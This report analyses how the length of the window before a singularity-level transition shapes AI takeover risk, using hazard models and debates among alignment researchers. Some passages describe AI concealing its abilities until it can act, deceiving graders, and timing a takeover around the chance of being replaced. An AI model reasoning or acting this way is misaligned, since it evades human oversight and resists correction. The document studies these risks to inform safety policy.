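# How the time before an AI singularity affects the risk of AI takeover

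## What is the window, and where does the idea come from?

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot take it back. Some accounts describe a sudden seizure of power, like a coup. In others, AI systems gradually come to run so much of the economy and its infrastructure that people can no longer overrule them. Some researchers who take the possibility seriously expect most of the danger to fall within a limited period, called the window in this report. The window begins when AI systems first become able to pose a serious risk of takeover and ends with a singularity-level transition, meaning technological change so fast that people can no longer follow or steer it, as in an economy that doubles every month.

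Buck Shlegeris guessed in a conference talk, *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* (2023), that the critical period would last one or two years. He works at Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely. His guess builds on a longer argument about how quickly AI will go from roughly human ability to something far greater.

AI labour is the work that AI systems do in place of people, including research on AI itself. The more a company or country relies on it, the more it matters what goals those systems pursue. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers train a modern AI system, repeatedly adjusting it so that its outputs score better on some measure, rather than writing its goals in directly. Shlegeris describes two ways in which a system could score well and still end in a takeover. The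 people who grade its answers may approve of manipulative ones because they lack information the system has about the results of its actions. Or the system may behave well throughout training but differently once it holds real power. Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, calls this second possibility the King Lear problem, after the king who hands his realm to the daughters who flatter him.

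Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes timelines from takeoff speed. A person can consistently believe that human-level AI is forty years away and that the transition from there will take a week.

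### Bostrom's three speeds

The usual categories for the speed of an AI takeoff come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A takeoff is the transition from human-level general intelligence to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom considers a fast or moderate takeoff likely but does not rule out a slow one.

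The reasoning starts from an equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom calls the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance". Once a machine reaches the human level, effort should rise, first because success attracts money and people, and then because the machine can work on its own improvement. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the machine's own work becomes the main source of further progress. Each gain in ability then adds to the effort behind the next, and unless the difficulty rises just as fast, growth keeps accelerating. People usually call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.

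The step that leads to the crossover is weak, and *Superintelligence 6* doubts it. A tool that helps to improve itself gains very little from the feedback loop until it does a large share of the work. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the improvement would save them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come only that much sooner.

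The same writer doubts some of the quick gains that Bostrom expects at the human level, such as a machine that suddenly reads the whole internet. Developers would presumably have made gains that easy long before. Events have supported this doubt. As Shlegeris noted in 2023, that year's chatbots had already trained on text from across the internet, and they were nowhere near able to replace people in general. This removes one reason to expect a sudden jump at the human level, but it doesn't affect the argument from the feedback loop.

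A window of one or two years would count as a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. The comparison is rough because Bostrom measures from the point when a machine reaches human level, and a system might become dangerous before or after that.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

The 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), shifted the argument from what happens after superintelligence to what happens before it. The essay makes two claims. The first is that a weaker version of any technology is easier to build than a stronger one, so somebody will build it first. The second is that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would have nearly as large an effect on the world. If both are true, AI will already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful systems arrive.

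Christiano turned this into a prediction that observers could check. In a slow takeoff, world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At the time of the debate, world output doubled about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the dispute for general readers. Doubling in 25 years requires growth of a little under 3% a year, doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

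Christiano expected years, rather than months or decades, to pass between "very powerful" AI, which might push economic growth to about 50% a year, and "incredibly powerful" AI, which could push it to 100%. This is the closest the essay comes to giving a length for the window, but the estimate is of the time between two growth rates and doesn't indicate at which of them AI could take over.

History offers some support for expecting the slower doubling first. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched estimates of world output going back to prehistory for any doubling that was not preceded by one taking at most four times as long. It found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having doubled in any earlier 4,000-year period, and it probably made a similar jump between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The records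 from these periods are thin. Still, on these figures such a jump would be rare but not unprecedented, since the start of farming was probably an exception, though the industrial revolution was not.

Christiano grants that some technologies did arrive abruptly, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception to the general pattern, and considers the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for a fast takeoff. A modest change in the brain separated a species with little effect on the planet from one that came to dominate it. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so many easy improvements were left unused, whereas AI companies do select for usefulness and will make such improvements as soon as they can find them. This seems reasonable, but it depends on the companies being able to find the improvements one at a time. By Alexander's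 account, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

The word "slow" has caused much confusion. Christiano's slow takeoff is slow only compared with Bostrom's fast one, and it implies that AI changes the world sooner, since weaker systems already have large effects. The blog post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that readers take "slow" to mean distant dates, when Christiano meant a smooth curve. A smooth takeoff can also be short. A commenter on the post imagines that training a superintelligence takes 10<sup>34</sup> arithmetic operations, and that training the first AI able to transform the economy takes about a third as many. Progress could then be smooth and still get from that first AI to superintelligence in a year.

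### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for a very fast takeoff since at least 2008, answered the essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano in a written chat. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree about whether there would be any economic sign of takeoff in advance. Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone, so output would not double in any four-year period before then.

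Part of the argument is that laws, licensing and slow-moving institutions limit how quickly any new technology spreads through the economy, however good it is. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little if approval and production take most of the time. Perfect machine translation would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. An AI takeover would not need legal approval, so AI could become capable of one while its effect on economic output is still small.

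Yudkowsky also thinks that small differences in ability can produce very large differences in what a system does. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait and do nothing suspicious, while an AI that can hide everything has a reason to act. The weaker system might exist only hours before the stronger one, and its good behaviour would falsely reassure its operators. Alexander gives an example with invented numbers, in which an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months and works out that it needs 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to hide its strength for a year, which looks to observers like disappointing progress.

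Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear pile. If each neutron sets off an average of 0.999 further neutrons, the reaction dies out, but in a pile of almost identical design where the average is 1.001, it grows without limit.

Christiano replied in the chat with a different way to estimate the speed. AI gets steadily more useful until its contribution to a field matches that of the people in it. The speed after that depends on how long AI then takes to become twice as useful, which Christiano put at about a year rather than weeks. The doublings might then come faster. In one example, AI makes all AI research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. If the pattern continued, these and all later doublings would fit into a year. Christiano thought AI would already have overtaken people while its ability was doubling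 every year, and could not see why this would happen only once it was doubling every ten seconds.

Christiano did say that Yudkowsky would be right if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day changed their minds. A very abrupt takeoff would then be likely.

The two positions predict much the same thing for the years before AI becomes very powerful, so the evidence that could settle the disagreement will come late. World output has never doubled within four years, which is consistent with both positions if takeoff has not begun. Yudkowsky's argument about regulation seems stronger than his argument about thresholds, because it doesn't depend on a jump in the technology. It shows that economic growth could be a poor warning of danger even if Christiano is right that AI itself improves smoothly. The threshold argument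 works only if the step from harmless to unstoppable is narrow, and the nuclear pile shows only that such steps exist in some physical systems.

### Shlegeris's one or two years

Shlegeris came to the question as an alignment researcher who had to decide what to work on. The talk describes an imaginary company, Magma, that is close to building AI powerful enough to transform the world. If Magma holds its AI back, another developer may deploy a dangerous system and cause a catastrophe, but if Magma uses its AI as fully as it can, the AI may carry out a coup. Magma also has many options in between, in which it uses its AI for some purposes and not others. It would want AI labour for tasks such as researching how to align stronger systems, checking the work of other AIs and repairing weak computer security, and it could need an enormous amount.

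Shlegeris described the job of an alignment researcher as making "a particular one- or two-year interval" go well. AI is not very important at the start of the interval. By the end, the economy is doubling every month or so, which would multiply output about 4,000 times in a year, and robots are building factories in space.

The time before the interval matters less to Shlegeris because AI is not yet strong enough to do drastic damage. This is partly a choice of focus, and Shlegeris admits to some worries about earlier AI. Shlegeris leaves out the time after the interval because AIs would by then be making so many decisions, so quickly, that nobody could keep up or do anything about it. Shlegeris compares this to growing old and losing mental capacity, when a person has to find trustworthy caretakers while still able to choose them. With AI, people's abilities stay the same but the world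 becomes too fast for them to follow, so they also have to make arrangements beforehand.

Audience members asked where the two years came from, and the answer was "just a guess about takeoff speeds". Shlegeris supposed that two years before the singularity, AIs do not have much ability to take over, and that afterwards they do, but was not strongly attached to the number. The talk offers no calculation or data for it.

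The guess also fits Christiano's slow takeoff less well than it first appears to. Suppose world output doubles in four years, then two, then one, with the doubling time continuing to halve. Monthly doublings arrive a little under four years after the four-year doubling ends. Two years before they arrive, the economy is already near the end of a two-year doubling, and AI is clearly important. Christiano's definition allows for sharper curves. But going from AI of little importance to monthly doublings within two years is a more sudden takeoff than the essay's general picture suggests, though a far slower one than Yudkowsky's.

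Shlegeris published the transcript in June 2023 with a preface saying that the talk now seemed "way too blasé" about the risk of AI takeover. Shlegeris put that risk at something like 10–20% if AI companies deployed transformative AI within ten years under a plan like the one in the talk. This had come to seem low because Shlegeris had once put the risk much higher and often argued with people who still did, but conversations with two other researchers, Ryan Greenblatt and Beth Barnes, corrected that impression. In the preface, Shlegeris calls it unacceptable for companies to impose such a risk on the world and presents the plan as one for developers who are already in dire circumstances. According to the preface, coordination might reduce the risk to about 1%, and one of the main ways to do this is to slow down at the end. Shlegeris would feel substantially safer if companies automated research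 and development over a decade instead of going through explosive growth in a single year.

In the talk itself, Shlegeris gave an overall "P-doom" of about 25%, which he said changed wildly from day to day. P-doom is slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. It covers every kind of AI catastrophe, whereas the 10–20% applies to takeover under one particular plan, so the difference does not show a change of mind. Both numbers are personal judgements.

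Other writers have since written about related periods. Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes a "sweet spot" in which AI can greatly improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. Carlsmith is unsure that such a period will come, and even less sure that it would last. The sweet spot would end roughly when the window opens, so the safest time to use AI labour may be before the window. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, the researcher Ajeya Cotra discussed "crunch time", when AI has begun to automate AI research and people must use the same systems for safety work.

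### What the two-year figure merges

The claim that the window lasts two years depends on two estimates, one of when AI becomes dangerous and one of when humans can no longer steer the world, and either could be wrong without the other. If AI systems become able to take over earlier than Shlegeris supposed, perhaps because they turn out to be unusually good at breaking into computers, the window opens earlier and lasts longer, even if the date of the singularity-level transition doesn't change. If a shortage of chips or electricity delays the transition, the window also lasts longer, because it ends later. Someone who hears only that the window has grown from two years to five therefore can't tell whether AI is now expected to become dangerous sooner or the transition is expected later.

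Yudkowsky's scenario does not fit the figure well, because in it the takeover causes the transition. Economic growth stays ordinary until an AI takes control, and the world changes beyond recognition afterwards. The window would close with the takeover and might last a few hours, regardless of the state of the economy.

AI progress could also follow different paths within a two-year window. AI might improve steadily, giving people most of that time to observe and test dangerous systems, each a little stronger than the last. It might instead improve slowly for 20 months and then make most of its progress in the last four. Or the systems might be capable of takeover from the first month and conceal it, so people would believe for the whole two years that the window had not yet opened.

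## Why would the chance of takeover depend on how long the window lasts?

A longer window raises the risk of takeover because people spend more months alongside systems that could take over, but it also lowers the risk because people have more months to learn how to make such systems safe. The net effect depends on how dangerous the wait is and how fast people learn, and a modest change in either can reverse it.

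### State hazard, transition hazard and safety knowledge

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* separates two kinds of risk. One of them, state hazard, comes from being in a dangerous situation and builds up for as long as the situation lasts. An asteroid is more likely to strike the Earth in the next century than in the next decade because a century is longer. For AI, state hazard comes from using a system that is able to take over. Each additional month of use gives the system more chances to act against its developers.

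Transition hazard, which Bostrom called step risk, comes from moving between situations, such as training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far AI advances, not how long the advance takes. If a new model will deceive its developers from the day they switch it on, it makes no difference whether they waited three months or three years after the previous model, unless they learned something in the meantime.

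The third quantity is the safety knowledge they gain, which includes methods for giving AI systems the intended goals, examining what happens inside them and testing them. This knowledge grows with time and lowers both hazards. Without it, a longer window would usually be more dangerous, because a slower rise in AI capability would add months of state hazard without changing the transition hazard.

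The chance of takeover during the window is one minus the exponential of minus the total hazard:

*P* = 1 − exp(−*H*)

*H* = (*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *h*<sub>T</sub>) + (*k*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub> + … + *k*<sub>N</sub>)

Here *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>T</sub> are the state hazards of the window's *T* months, and *k*<sub>1</sub> to *k*<sub>N</sub> are the transition hazards of its *N* steps up in capability. Each hazard measures how likely takeover is in that month or at that step if it has not already happened.

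The formula uses an exponential because takeover can happen only once. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the chance of takeover is about 11%, because a takeover in January rules out another in February. The gap widens as the total hazard grows. A total of 1 gives a 63% chance, and a total of 1.39 gives 75%.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose developers make one large step in AI capability at the end of the window. The transition hazard would be 1.0 if they took the step today, and every 12 months of safety work halves it. Until they take the step, the systems already in use carry a constant state hazard.

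At a state hazard of 0.02 a month, a 12-month window has a total hazard of 0.74 (0.24 from the months and 0.5 from the step), which gives a 52% chance of takeover. A 36-month window has a total hazard of 0.845 (0.72 from the months and 0.125 from the step), which gives a 57% chance, so tripling the window slightly raises the risk. If the state hazard is only 0.005 a month, tripling the window lowers the chance of takeover from 43% to 26%.

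| Length of window | State hazard 0.02 a month | State hazard 0.005 a month | State hazard starts at 0.02 and halves every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 52% | 43% | 49% |
| 18 months | 51% | 36% | 44% |
| 36 months | 57% | 26% | 35% |
| 42 months | 60% | 26% | 33% |
| 60 months | 71% | 28% | 31% |

Lengthening the window first lowers the risk of takeover and then raises it, because each extra month removes less transition hazard than the last but adds the same state hazard. A month of safety work removes about 5.6% of the remaining transition hazard. After 12 months that hazard is 0.5, so another month removes 0.028, which is more than the 0.02 it adds in state hazard. After 24 months it is 0.25, and another month removes only 0.014. The risk is lowest near 18 months, where the two amounts are equal. If each month added 0.005 in state hazard instead, the risk would be lowest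 near 42 months.

The best length for the window depends only on the speed of learning and the ratio between the two hazards. Someone who thinks both hazards are ten times smaller should prefer the same length, though the choice then matters much less.

In the last column of the table, the only change is that safety work lowers the state hazard as fast as it lowers the transition hazard. This might happen if better monitoring also made the systems already in use safer. Lengthening the window then always reduces the total risk, even though the state hazard starts at the higher figure. The state risk added by each extra month and the transition risk removed by it shrink at the same rate, so whichever is larger at the start stays larger. With these numbers, a longer window always helps if the state hazard starts below about 0.058 a month and always hurts if it starts above that. Whether safety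 work makes current systems safer, or only future ones, therefore matters as much as the size of the state hazard.

All three columns assume that safety knowledge grows with time. If it grows with wealth or technical progress instead, the case for waiting is weaker. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a 2020 model of economic growth by Leopold Aschenbrenner that works this way. In the model, larger economies face a greater risk of catastrophe each year, but societies shift spending towards safety as they get richer. Faster growth can then lower the total risk, because people live through fewer dangerous years before they can afford enough safety.

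The argument for moving quickly is strongest where all the risk is state risk, which accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) covers state risk first and transition risk separately. The argument would favour a short window if most useful safety work can't be done until stronger AI is available to do it.

### Gan's takeoff model

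Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, develops this reasoning more fully in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The paper follows one leading AI company between two milestones. The first is an Automated Coder, AI that a leading company would keep using to write software even if that meant giving up its human software engineers. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. This period only roughly matches the window, because it starts and ends at set levels of AI ability, while the window starts when AI can take over and ends when people have lost any power to steer.

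The model has three parts: computing power, capability and safety knowledge.

The company's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, half of it goes to research on stronger AI, 5% to safety research and the remaining 45% to serving customers.

Capability rises from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. How fast it rises depends partly on the computing power devoted to research, with diminishing returns, so that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. It also depends on how good the AI already is, because the company uses its own models as researchers. With the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning. At full speed, capability takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, and the second half of that rise happens in the last three months.

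Safety knowledge, *S*, grows by the same amount each month if the safety share stays constant. Half of this growth needs no dedicated computing power, because a company also learns by studying the models it uses.

These quantities determine the hazard at each moment:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × exp(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state hazard of a model at the current level of capability, and *k* is the transition hazard per unit of capability gained, both without any safety knowledge. Multiplying *k* by the speed gives the transition hazard per month, so a company that gains capability twice as fast has twice the monthly transition hazard for half as many months. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards by the same factor. With Gan's numbers, each month of safety research cuts all later hazard by 8.3%, so eight months of research cuts it by about half.

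Those numbers are assumptions, not measurements. Gan takes the main ones from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. The group supposes that a full-speed climb takes 1.5 years and has a 75% chance of ending in irreversible takeover, and that regulation could reduce that chance to around 40%. Under this regulation, outside assessors would judge each company's risk and the government would cap it. The group describes itself as highly uncertain and offers the figures "for the sake of example".

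Gan also assumes that state and transition hazard each make up half of the danger at full speed, and that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the climb in capability. Hazard per month therefore rises from about 0.005 at the start to 1.2 at the end, a rate at which takeover within a month would be about 70% likely. Gan treats the danger as ending at TED-AI, assuming that such a system can help align its successors if people still control it.

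Gan's most consequential step is setting the speed of learning. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of takeover, so Gan treats the regulation in the AI Futures Project's example as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues, and calculates how fast learning must be for the pause to lower the chance of takeover from 75% to 40%. At full speed, the total hazard is 1.386, which corresponds to the 75% chance. The pause itself adds only 0.018 because the first models are not very dangerous, and the extra knowledge reduces the hazard after the pause to 0.493. The new total is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% chance.

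The benefit of time is therefore both an input to the model and a result. The AI Futures Project did not attribute the whole fall from 75% to 40% to delay. It argues that caps on risk would also push companies to adopt safer but costlier designs, monitor their systems more closely and withdraw a model caught misbehaving. If part of the fall comes from those measures, Gan's figure for what a month of research achieves is too high.

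*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that, on its fitted numbers, a longer climb is far safer. It varies the share of computing power that companies put into research on stronger AI, while holding the safety share at 5%. The chance of catastrophe is 81% for a climb of 14.6 months, 75% for 18 months, 47% for 30 months, 12% for 55 months and 6% for 69 months, where it is still falling slightly. Around the 18-month pace, a month of delay lowers the total hazard by about 0.083, because the extra knowledge removes roughly 0.108 and the longer exposure to dangerous systems adds 0.026.

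How much a delay helps depends on the 75% figure. Gan also tries 25%, a probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. A month of delay at the 18-month pace is then worth 0.017 instead of 0.083, about a fifth as much.

Gan also repeats the main calculations for a full-speed climb of 36 months instead of 18, and most comparisons between policies come out the same way. This check cannot show whether a naturally slower takeoff is safer, because Gan adjusts the hazards so that both climbs have the same 75% risk.

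A longer window raises the risk if safety research achieves nothing. Gan's example is a rule that limits research on stronger AI to 7.7% of computing power, which lengthens AI development from 18 months to 30. The rule greatly lowers the risk of catastrophe if safety research is productive. If the research is useless, the rule raises that risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at every dangerous level of capability without learning more about safety.

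One exception is that a 12-month pause at the very beginning lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research is useless. The company's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so afterwards the company moves through the dangerous capability levels faster and spends less time at each. This assumes that transition hazard depends only on how much capability is gained. If faster progress makes each unit of capability gained more dangerous, the pause could leave the risk unchanged or even raise it.

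The pause shows that the length of the window is not enough to settle the risk, because it also matters when the extra months come. Gan works out the value of a month's pause at each point in the climb:

value of a month = *m* × *A* − *w*

Here *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the hazard still ahead and *w* is the state hazard of standing still. At the start, *mA* − *w* is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls during the climb and turns negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is already very dangerous, and little hazard remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

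The AI Futures Project takes the opposite view and prioritizes slowing down late. It argues that going too fast is most dangerous then, and that the time is worth more because smarter AI systems can help with the safety work. In Gan's calculations, the best time for a 12-month pause is still the beginning if safety research becomes three times as productive over the climb. If half of what people learn early stops being useful by the end, the best time moves only to about month two. If both are true, it moves to month nine. The case for slowing down late therefore depends heavily on whether early safety lessons still hold for stronger systems.

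Late delay can also increase the total risk if learning is slow. Gan considers a cap on monthly hazard, which makes a company slow down whenever it would otherwise exceed the cap, mostly near the end. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the fitted case, the company runs up to 52 months late and the total risk is 20 points higher than at full speed, because a low hazard over so many months adds up to more than a high hazard over a few. At the same productivity, the rule that limits research to 7.7% of computing power delays the company by only 12 months and lowers the risk by 15 points. Part of that advantage comes from a requirement to spend a quarter of computing power on safety. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that a company can do more safety work without delay by taking the computing power from customers.

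### What the hazard formula leaves out

In Gan's model, the hazard at any moment depends on how capable the AI is, how fast it is improving and how much safety knowledge exists. It does not depend on how people have reacted to what has happened so far. In a window of several years, those reactions could greatly raise or lower the risk.

A longer window leaves more time for serious but recoverable accidents, which could serve as warnings. After Chernobyl, people treated nuclear power as needing extensive safeguards. A comparable AI accident might lead them to treat AI the same way, and safety knowledge would then grow faster than Gan's steady rate. But people may also get used to AI over a longer window. Each month in which a stronger system causes no disaster makes those who worry look more alarmist, and people who find a system reliable stop checking its work.

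The formula implies that an uneventful period should reassure people only slightly. Suppose people cannot tell whether the state hazard is 0.02 or 0.005 a month, and think the two equally likely. The chance of a year without takeover is 79% at the higher hazard and 94% at the lower one, so after a quiet year they should raise the probability of the lower hazard from 50% to about 54%. Most people would probably relax far more than this justifies. The quiet year would be even weaker evidence if a system were hiding its abilities, as in Yudkowsky's scenario.

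Growing dependence on AI would probably make a given model more dangerous the longer it is in use. Over several years, companies and governments would hand more of their work to AI, lose the staff who used to do it and find it harder to switch the systems off. Gan's state hazard doesn't include this effect. It rises with capability and falls with safety knowledge, but it doesn't rise with time, so a given model is no more dangerous in its third year of use than in its first.

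Countries have a mixed record of giving up useful technologies. They restricted the pesticide DDT after it had nearly wiped out several bird species, and armies could give up chemical weapons without losing much, because these do little against a prepared opponent. South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up all their nuclear weapons, but no major nuclear power has given up a credible deterrent. People have mostly stopped when the harm was visible and the sacrifice small. Giving up AI would be a very large sacrifice for an economy that had run on it for several years.

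In the worked example, the best window would be shorter if the state hazard rose with dependence on AI. This could be true even when safety knowledge is growing well, because knowing how to make a system safe is of limited use to people who depend on it too much to turn it off while they fix it.

What happens in one month may also change the risk in later months. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes that AI could cause an existential catastrophe through an accumulation of smaller harms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises the idea as a "boiling frog scenario", in which these harms weaken economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. This might begin with mass unemployment, which has often led to unrest, and governments in a political crisis are poorly placed to regulate AI. The formula can include such effects only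 if each month's hazard depends on what happened in earlier months. A sum of fixed monthly hazards would understate the risk of a long window in which harms accumulate.

When takeoff is very fast, one small project may get far ahead before anyone else can react, and the outcome depends on how careful its staff are. In a slower takeoff, outsiders have more time to notice that a project looks dangerous and to restrain it. But more companies and countries also have time to build dangerous systems of their own.

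In the worked example, if each developer adds a state hazard of 0.005 a month, four developers add 0.02. Even if the transition hazard stays the same, the safest window shrinks from about 42 months to about 18. Gan's main results on competition exclude this effect by assuming that, at a given pace, the industry's total hazard is the same however many companies there are. In a variant where each additional company brings its own hazard, the total risk rises with the number of companies in every case Gan calculates, from one company to five. Gan (2026) also finds, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, that a slowdown by only some actors can be worse than none under certain rules that lower the leading country's own risk while a rival keeps racing.

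In the formula, dividing one large jump into many small steps does not by itself change the chance of takeover, although people often assume that a long window brings smaller steps and is safer for that reason. One step with a transition hazard of 1.0 gives a 63% chance of takeover, and so do ten steps with a hazard of 0.1 each.

Dividing AI progress into smaller steps lowers the total chance of takeover if the danger of a step grows faster than its size. An AI only slightly stronger than one that engineers already understand is less likely to surprise them, and they are more likely to catch a fault before it causes a catastrophe. If the danger grew with the square of the step's size, replacing a single step that has a hazard of 1 with ten equal steps would give each a hazard of 0.01, and the total chance of takeover would fall from 63% to about 10%.

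Small steps can also get less scrutiny. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and others later examined the fear that particle collisions at CERN could destroy the Earth. In both cases there was a single identifiable moment of danger. Gradual AI progress has no such moment. Each new model is only a little stronger than the last, which seemed fine, so developers may stop making a new case for safety each time. If ten steps with careless checks carry 0.15 each, the chance of takeover rises to 78%.

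People have sometimes acted cautiously without one dramatic threshold to prompt them. In 1975, at the Asilomar conference, biologists agreed to limit research on recombinant DNA until they knew more about its dangers. The example is hopeful, but it is a poor guide to how AI companies would behave, because the biologists were a small scientific community without much money at stake.

**Danger after the window.** Gan's baseline counts no hazard after TED-AI, but an AI with good goals might not stop other people from building a dangerous one. It might refuse to police research out of respect for human independence and curiosity. Its owners might also make it dangerous later by changing its goals.

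Time inside the window can be more valuable if danger continues after TED-AI. Gan tests a version in which state hazard persists after TED-AI and then declines as safety research continues, again with a total risk of 75% at full speed. In this version, a cap on monthly hazard that delays the company by a year lowers the risk by 52 percentage points, compared with about 10 in the baseline. The effect is larger because knowledge gained late in the climb keeps reducing the hazard in the years that follow, whereas in the baseline little risk remains for it to reduce.

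## What marks the start and the end of the window?

The start of the window depends on AI systems' skills, the access people have given them, and whether many copies would act together. Researchers could define its end in several ways, giving dates that may be years apart.

### What a takeover would need

AI may not have to be superintelligent to take over. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human skills would be dangerous enough if they sought to disempower humanity and there were about as many of them as people. An AI company would not reach such numbers just by automating its own research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has discussed a company with the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person, which is the work of about a million people. But a head count is only a rough guide, because a million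 tireless experts in hacking and strategy could be more dangerous than a much larger number of ordinary people.

A system also needs a motive to take over. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives three reasons a model might do serious damage: it might pursue dangerous goals persistently, pursue them only in some situations, or make an innocent mistake when the stakes are high. A takeover would probably require persistent goals, because a system that pursued dangerous goals only in some situations would struggle to carry out a plan lasting months.

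The opportunity for a takeover comes from how people use AI. Anthropic's report focuses on heavy use inside powerful organisations, such as AI developers or governments that let models write large amounts of critical code. The window could therefore open without a new model if a government gave an existing one much wider access.

Coordination may be easier for AIs than for people. Human conspirators have to recruit others who may betray them, while copies of one model might all have the same goals. But copies working on different tasks could behave differently, and models from rival companies could have conflicting goals. Greenblatt expects the danger to depend heavily on how many systems are misaligned, how consistent their goals are, and how closely they coordinate.

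Motive is the hardest of these conditions to check, because a system that wanted to take over would have good reason to hide it. A cautious approach is to ignore motive and date the start of the window to when the systems in use could first take over if they tried.

### Why mass unemployment may come too late as a warning

Karnofsky doubts the common view that unemployment is the next problem AI will bring and that any threat to human control is much more distant. If AI replaced the more than three million Americans who drive trucks, most of them would find other jobs, as workers have done through earlier waves of automation. To keep them out of work for good, AI would have to outperform them at essentially every job they could do, including those that need manual skill or a good manner with people. Automation elsewhere could even raise the pay for such jobs by making society richer.

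Karnofsky estimates that AI that made these workers permanently unemployable could do everything that perhaps a tenth of humanity can do. He finds it odd to expect decades to pass between that and AI that can do everything successful scientists and engineers do. AI that can automate science could even come first, because it might not need to match people at manual work or social contact. It could then speed up technological progress enormously and threaten humanity while most people still had jobs.

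Low unemployment would therefore be poor evidence of safety, but AI able to do research might still be unable to take over straight away. If it could not do manual work, it would still need people to generate its electricity, make its chips and repair its data centres, so getting rid of people would put the AI itself at risk.

### Early and late takeover

Greenblatt distinguishes early takeovers from late ones. In an early takeover, AI systems seize power while people still run industry and the armed forces. They might do this with technology or persuasion far beyond the human level. Without those, they would need their own industrial base, or their hardware would eventually fail with nobody to maintain it. Greenblatt thinks systems of about human ability might succeed in an early takeover if they were fast and very well coordinated, but is unsure whether they could keep themselves running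 afterwards.

In a late takeover, people have already given AI most of what it needs to take over. AI systems run factories and laboratories, and perhaps robot armies that rival countries have built against each other. They behave well, curing diseases and making everyone richer, until people get in their way. Greenblatt thinks this may be the most plausible version of a takeover.

A misaligned system would have reasons both to wait and to hurry. Waiting would bring it more robots, more computing power and more influence over the economy. But while it waits, its developers might replace it with a newer model that has different goals, or people might get better at detecting misaligned systems and agree to restrain them. Greenblatt adds that a system might simply be impatient.

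Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 10% chance of success if it acts now and would have a 60% chance in two years. If there is a 50% chance that its developers replace it before then, waiting gives it a 30% chance, so waiting is better. If the chance of replacement is 90%, waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so acting now is better. A system that expected its successors to share its goals would have much less reason to hurry.

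Rapid replacement of models could thus lead to more early attempts, many of which would fail. Greenblatt sees some hope in this, because developers who caught a system making such an attempt could study what had gone wrong and show others that the danger was real. Not everyone would be convinced, since people at other companies might blame one developer's training methods or say that the system could not have done much harm anyway.

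The risk might also grow too gradually for the window to have a clear start. Greenblatt thinks that when a company first automates all its work, the chance of takeover at any given moment is probably not very high. After that, it rises if the AI systems improve faster than the safeguards, and falls if the safeguards improve faster. The start of the window would then depend on how much risk someone chooses to count as serious. If the risk is growing, a threshold of 0.1% a month would put the start earlier than a threshold of 1% a month.

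### Where AI systems stood in late 2026

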